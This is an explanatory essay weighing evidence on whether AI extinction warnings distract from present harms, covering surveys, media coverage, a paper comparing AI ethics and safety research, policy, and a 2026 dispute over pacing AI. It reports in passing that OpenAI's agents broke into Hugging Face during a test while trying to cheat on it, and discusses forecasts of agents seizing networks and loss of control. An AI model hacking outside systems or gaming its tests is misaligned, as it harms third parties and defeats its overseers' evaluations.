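Hoes said cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. This wording is closer to the evidence than the paper's title. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

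### Which messages make people act

Concern does not always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

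Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test made people choose between messages, so it comes closer to the competition for attention that critics describe than separate ratings do. The extinction message lost, which makes it unlikely that warnings of extinction could push jobs or child safety out of a public campaign. But the test did not compare people who had heard such warnings with people who had not, so it can't measure whether the warnings displace other concerns. It also measured only relative appeal, and a message that comes last can still worry people.

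With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can also distort the result. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they consider existential risk real and serious. They had little reason to want this finding, so it is somewhat more credible.

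### Media coverage

Critics have often blamed journalists as well as technology leaders. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists accuse industry figures of monopolising the discussion and say that reporters who invite forecasts of disaster do the public a disservice.

The evidence for this version is thin. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often involves existential themes. The research shows that such stories exist, but not that they replaced other stories. Internet search data is a poor substitute because it records what readers look for, not what editors publish. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI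 regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

Warnings can also give critics a chance to be heard. The pause letter led Reuters to publish an article in which Mitchell talked about present harms. One article proves little, but it shows why researchers would need to count stories about present harms as well as extinction to test the charge of distraction. They would also need to compare outlets or countries that gave the 2023 warnings a lot of coverage with those that gave them little.

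### What 3,555 research papers show

In their comparison of AI ethics and AI safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much the two communities discuss each other's work. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two leading conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The papers date up to July 2025.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the other for how far it combines the concerns of both fields. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high. This produces four "modes of engagement":

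| Mode | Discussion of the other field | Combination of both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

A paper in the coexistence group might treat fairness and safety as connected without discussing where the two fields disagree. A bridging paper examines the disagreement and looks for common ground. Confrontational papers reject the other side's approach. Some ethics papers, for example, argue that fears about losing control of AI are based on abilities that real systems often lack. Confrontational papers were rare in both fields, though more than four times as common in ethics (1.48%) as in safety (0.34%).

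The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, which their scores can't detect. A paper on errors in facial recognition may have no reason to discuss AI agents that seek power. Many "disengaged" papers also mention the other field in passing. These make up 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers.

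The language model's scores also need some caution. To check them, the two researchers scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the researchers' scores.

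The smaller numbers are the least certain. If 3% of the papers the model labelled disengaged were mislabelled, about 100 papers would be missing from the other groups, which total only 163. On average, a sample of 100 would include only three of these errors. Even then, over nine in ten papers would still be disengaged, so the broad conclusion would hold.

### Problems that both fields study

The two fields have more in common than the lack of discussion suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field, and one of the two researchers then labelled the papers in random order, using their titles and abstracts. The shared problems included AI systems that people cannot understand, unreliable tests, undisclosed training data, weak governance and malicious use.

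Ethics and safety researchers often approach the same problem differently. When an AI system makes an opaque decision, ethics researchers tend to ask whether the person affected gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often study the system's internal workings so that developers can monitor and control it. Both groups would benefit from better ways of explaining what a model does.

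In the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, the most common theme was whether tests of AI justify the conclusions people draw from them. It appeared in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Another shared problem is that one safeguard can undermine another. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that methods of reducing toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups. A company that assigns toxicity and fairness to different teams might not notice this effect.

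These papers also rarely rejected a risk or remedy outright. A second language model recorded 1,254 instances of a paper discussing a particular risk or remedy, and the paper disputed it in only 1.36% of them. Nobody independently checked this part of the coding.

The study is evidence that the two fields mostly work separately, but it can't show whether one has taken researchers or money from the other. For example, the papers would not show whether a doctoral student chose safety over ethics because safety had more funding. The totals for the two fields are nearly equal because of how the two researchers built the collection, so they don't show that the fields are the same size. A 2023 article in Scientific American argued that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics with disproportionate industry funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, and they acknowledge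 that it may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields.

### Law and funding

The most consequential version of the distraction claim is about law. Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim by asking whether politicians did concentrate on future risks, whether warnings of extinction were the cause, and whether present harms were neglected as a result. They found evidence against the first point. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

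Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". Their examples refute the strong version, that the warnings stop politicians from acting on present harms altogether, but don't rule out a weaker one, that politicians would have done more without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, someone worried about discrimination has good reason to remove biased and toxic material from training data, which may seem pointless to someone worried about extinction.

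Two later decisions look more like displacement. The UK's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work, and the EU postponed its rules for hiring software but not its powers over frontier models. But officials gave other reasons for both decisions. In the EU, one reason was that technical standards were late. The EU example would be much stronger with evidence that officials had moved staff from those standards to frontier models.

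The timing of the British decision also suggests another explanation, that governments may have become more interested in economic growth and security. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The UK institute dropped bias that same month. If extinction warnings had been holding back work on bias, that work should have gained support when the warnings lost influence, but support for both fell at the same time.

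The evidence about money is the weakest. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Work on present harms could therefore attract large sums even when talk of extinction was at its height. But Harris did not say over what period the money would be spent or how much of it was new. To find out whether donors had switched causes, researchers would have to track the same foundations from before 2023 and see which grants shrank as AI safety grants grew.

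## The autumn 2026 dispute over evidence for catastrophe

The argument over extinction warnings intensified again in September 2026. More of it than before was about how much evidence of a coming catastrophe a government or company needs before it slows AI down.

### A resignation, an estimate and a plan to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers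 carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Other researchers had given similar warnings. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But Coxon's post reached far more people, with over 115 million views in two days. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible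 loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He accepted that the breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that more capable agents with equally bad goals could, within 6 to 12 months, use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in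 damage.

By "pacing" Amodei meant giving companies time to make their models safe, not halting all training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
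3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei's botnet forecast is easier to check than Hubinger's estimate. By September 2027 researchers could test whether groups of agents can seize and hold a large simulated network. The forecast is still an inference from a few incidents and a short trend, and it assumes defenders won't improve quickly enough to stop such an attack.

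### What the critics accept

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that Coxon could report what people at the two companies believe, but he saw less reason to think that these people understand how the world works outside their technical field. Even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he had never seen a convincing account.

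This is a good objection to confident talk of extinction by 2030, but a weaker one to Christiano's warning, because people could permanently lose control of AI, or die in enormous numbers, without everyone dying. Marcus himself wrote that AI is already causing harm and poses "many real risks", and he considered the growing power of AI companies highly dangerous.

The science writer Philip Ball was harsher in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He thought Coxon and Hubinger sincere but complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. Ball rightly found this answer inadequate, because the breach was far from an existential risk. He still called the dangers of AI "real and present", listing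 fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy, and wanted urgent legislation.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepted more of the warning. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he worried that discussing it would leave no room for anything else, such as policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

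A poll from the week of Coxon's resignation gives some reason to doubt that fear of extinction had displaced fear for jobs. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that about 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, while 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. The polling firm is aligned with the Democratic Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions. The result still fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on public opinion. But Mollick's concern was partly about policy, which neither the poll nor the experiments measured.

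Franzen, a technology journalist, was more worried about people using AI to kill and oppress one another. He argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human survival. The argument is weak because skill at reaching a goal doesn't guarantee that the goal is good. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used their skill to try to cheat on a test.

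All four critics therefore accept that AI can do serious harm. Some of them, like the people they criticise, are also concerned about who controls it. Coxon said private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI, and Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving companies this power whether or not extinction is likely.

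### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already set out a fuller sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society. They reject utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species.

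Their main argument about the economy is that a new ability takes a long time to have large effects, because companies have to build products around it, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. For example, a hospital might buy a model that reads scans better than its doctors and still need years to test it, connect it to patient records and retrain staff. These delays give people time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for any of this, so they make a separate argument about misuse. They argue for resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands.

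Kapoor and Narayanan developed this argument in May 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view on jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe three features that make an intervention more extraordinary: it restricts people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

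Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and was possible partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. They are more favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

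By these standards, the first step of Amodei's plan is modest because Anthropic volunteered for it. Mandatory limits on the pace of progress would be much more extraordinary. But the second feature fits misuse better than loss of control. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, restricting the developer burdens a company that did not commit the crime. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, so stricter rules for such tests would fall on the company responsible.

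In a conference speech in July 2026 (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*), Narayanan qualified the framework, calling it correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". He also denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up its own development. This doesn't refute Narayanan's view of jobs, since employers still need time to change how they work. It is a bigger problem for the argument about misuse, because faster progress gives defenders less time to build resilience.

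Critics have also challenged the claim that society will be slow to use AI where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited medical device regulation as one of several strong limits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds by citing a major website's chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. This example shows that a company can be reckless with a product used by millions, but it is weak evidence about medicine, where the rules are much stricter. The Hugging Face breach is a better counterexample, since slow adoption cannot prevent damage that begins in a company's own tests.

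*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but points out that they describe what they consider the median outcome. Preparing for a catastrophe also requires considering less likely outcomes, just as a homeowner who correctly expects the house not to burn down can still have good reason to buy insurance.

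### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

An insurer sets the price of that policy using records of earlier fires. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can do anything similar for extinction caused by AI. They considered three ways of estimating a probability:

- Past cases: insurers have records of many accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction.
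- Theory: astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do.
- Personal judgement: forecasters can give a number, but nobody can measure their skill at predicting a unique event.

They concluded that governments should not use such numbers to justify costly restrictions and should prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

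AI researchers commonly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes much higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates far below 1%, though often for different events and dates. The starting assumption can determine the estimate. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic on the forum starts by assuming that the chance in any given decade is far below 1%, and finds little evidence to raise it.

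Waiting will provide little evidence of who was right. If the true chance of extinction over ten years were 10%, people would still have a 90% chance of surviving, and if they did, a forecaster who had said 0.01% would look just as good as one who had said 10%. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Ball went too far in suggesting that a number like Hubinger's is "not how probabilities work". Surgeons sometimes have to estimate the risk of an operation that few people have had, and patients reasonably want to know it. But a surgeon has seen related operations succeed and fail, whereas Hubinger has no earlier superintelligence to compare with. His 10% is best understood as a sign of how worried he is, and it would be a mistake to use it in a calculation as though it were a measured rate.

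A government that leaves the number out must still make a judgement. Ministers who refuse to restrict AI development are acting as if the risk is too small to justify restrictions, or as if restrictions would be too burdensome or ineffective. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice avoids this problem only for policies that are worthwhile at any level of risk. The case for banning more powerful AI depends on the level of risk, so anyone deciding whether to support a ban needs at least a rough view of the danger.

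### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst when the harm is irreversible, because conclusive evidence might not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

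A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The quoted claim is true if extinction happens, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. The same reasoning would give priority to any imaginable way of ending humanity, however far-fetched, so the argument needs some evidence that extinction from AI is plausible.

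Amodei's change of mind illustrates the drawback of acting too early. He wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. By 2026 he considered models a rich source of information about what can go wrong. On this view, the value of a delay depends on what researchers can do with the time.

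The evidence can also change faster than institutions do. In July 2025 Brookings argued that more urgent harms should come before extreme risks, especially as researchers had limited resources. It also noted some evidence that AI progress had slowed. METR's assessment has since superseded that evidence, though limited resources are still a good reason to set priorities. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that deep uncertainty makes it tempting to delay action and that "delay carries its own risks". A government can reduce these risks by hiring people who can test models and giving them legal access to AI companies, even before it decides whether to slow AI down.

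### An example with invented figures

Suppose one use of AI is certain to cause 1,000 deaths a year for ten years, or 10,000 in total. Suppose there is also some chance, over the same decade, of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. Multiplying that chance by 10 million gives the expected number of deaths from the catastrophe, which is the average number it would cause if the decade could be repeated many times.

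| Estimated chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | One-tenth |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100 times |

If four expert estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, they don't establish which problem is bigger. Averaging them doesn't help much, because the highest estimate largely determines the result. The average is about 2.8%, but it falls to 0.37% without that estimate.

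Governments also need to know what their money can achieve. Suppose the same budget could pay for any one of three programmes. The first would prevent half of the certain deaths, and the second would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. The third would prevent 2,000 of the certain deaths and cut the chance of the catastrophe by a twentieth.

| Programme | Expected lives saved if the chance is 0.01% | Expected lives saved if the chance is 10% |
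|---|---|---|
| Certain harm only | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Catastrophe only | 100 | 100,000 |
| Both | 2,050 | 52,000 |

The first two programmes save equal numbers of lives at a chance of 0.5%, five times the level at which the two harms are equal. Spending the next million dollars on the larger of two risks can therefore be the worse choice if nobody knows how to reduce that risk by much. The third programme is never the best in this table, but it is never close to useless, so it is attractive to a government that cannot tell which column is right.

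Irreversibility is a reason to give the catastrophe more weight than its expected death toll alone would justify. A government that neglects the certain harm will see people dying and can change its policy the following year. After the catastrophe, a change of policy would come too late for 10 million people, and there might be no functioning government to make it. But a later change also comes too late for the 1,000 people who die each year, so irreversibility does not justify treating their deaths as a minor consequence of preparing for something worse.

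The harm done by prevention can reverse the answer again. If slowing AI for two years halved the chance of the catastrophe but delayed a medicine that saves 30,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to 60,000 deaths. If the chance of catastrophe was 1%, the slowdown would save 50,000 expected lives, fewer than the delay would lose, but at 10% it would save 500,000 and be clearly worthwhile. Amodei has to take the harm from delay seriously, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, suggests that this harm may be smaller than people assume, because slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only research on very large language models. Many impressive systems, including ones that study proteins, have little to do with such models.

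The two sides can most easily agree on measures that help with both kinds of risk. Better protection for hospital computers would help against ordinary criminals as well as a swarm of AI agents. Incident reports help victims of today's failures and may reveal early signs of worse ones. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check for both kinds of danger if their instructions cover both. These measures would not satisfy someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, because they might leave most of the risk in place.

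### Commercial interest on both sides

Ball suggested that alarm about AI might be "a kind of salesmanship". Marcus argued that a decade of such talk had made the leading AI companies richer and that investors put in billions more after each new warning. Investors could also have been responding to better products, as they may have been after the warnings of 2023.

The charge is hard to apply to Coxon. He told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but he is unlikely to have been promoting the company when he admitted that it has no plan for its most dangerous product.

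Amodei's interests are more obvious. He wrote his essay weeks before Anthropic filed to go public, and he presented coordinated pacing as a way to improve safety without giving up commercial advantage. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) observes that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that struggles to afford the race has a financial reason to want everyone to slow down, and industry-wide rules could make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

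Reassurance can be profitable too, as it is for developers that want to avoid regulation. Governments that want economic growth or military power also have reasons to play down the danger. Some individual critics have books to sell. Mollick was discussing his new book in his interview, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were turning their essay into a book for publication in 2027. These interests are much smaller than a stake in an AI company, but dismissing arguments because of any financial motive would exclude almost everyone.

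If a company has a motive to warn of disaster, its warnings are weaker evidence that its models are dangerous, but the motive doesn't show that the models are safe. If the company would give the same warning either way, the public learns nothing from it. The sensible response is to ask for evidence that other people can check.

The evidence for catastrophe is difficult to assess because AI companies hold much of it. The subtitle of Ball's article says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This is only half right, because insiders have more to gain but also see models and data that outsiders don't. Anthropic, for instance, removed key evidence from METR's published assessment. Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap, but only if companies let them publish findings that would hurt sales as well as findings that make the technology look powerful.
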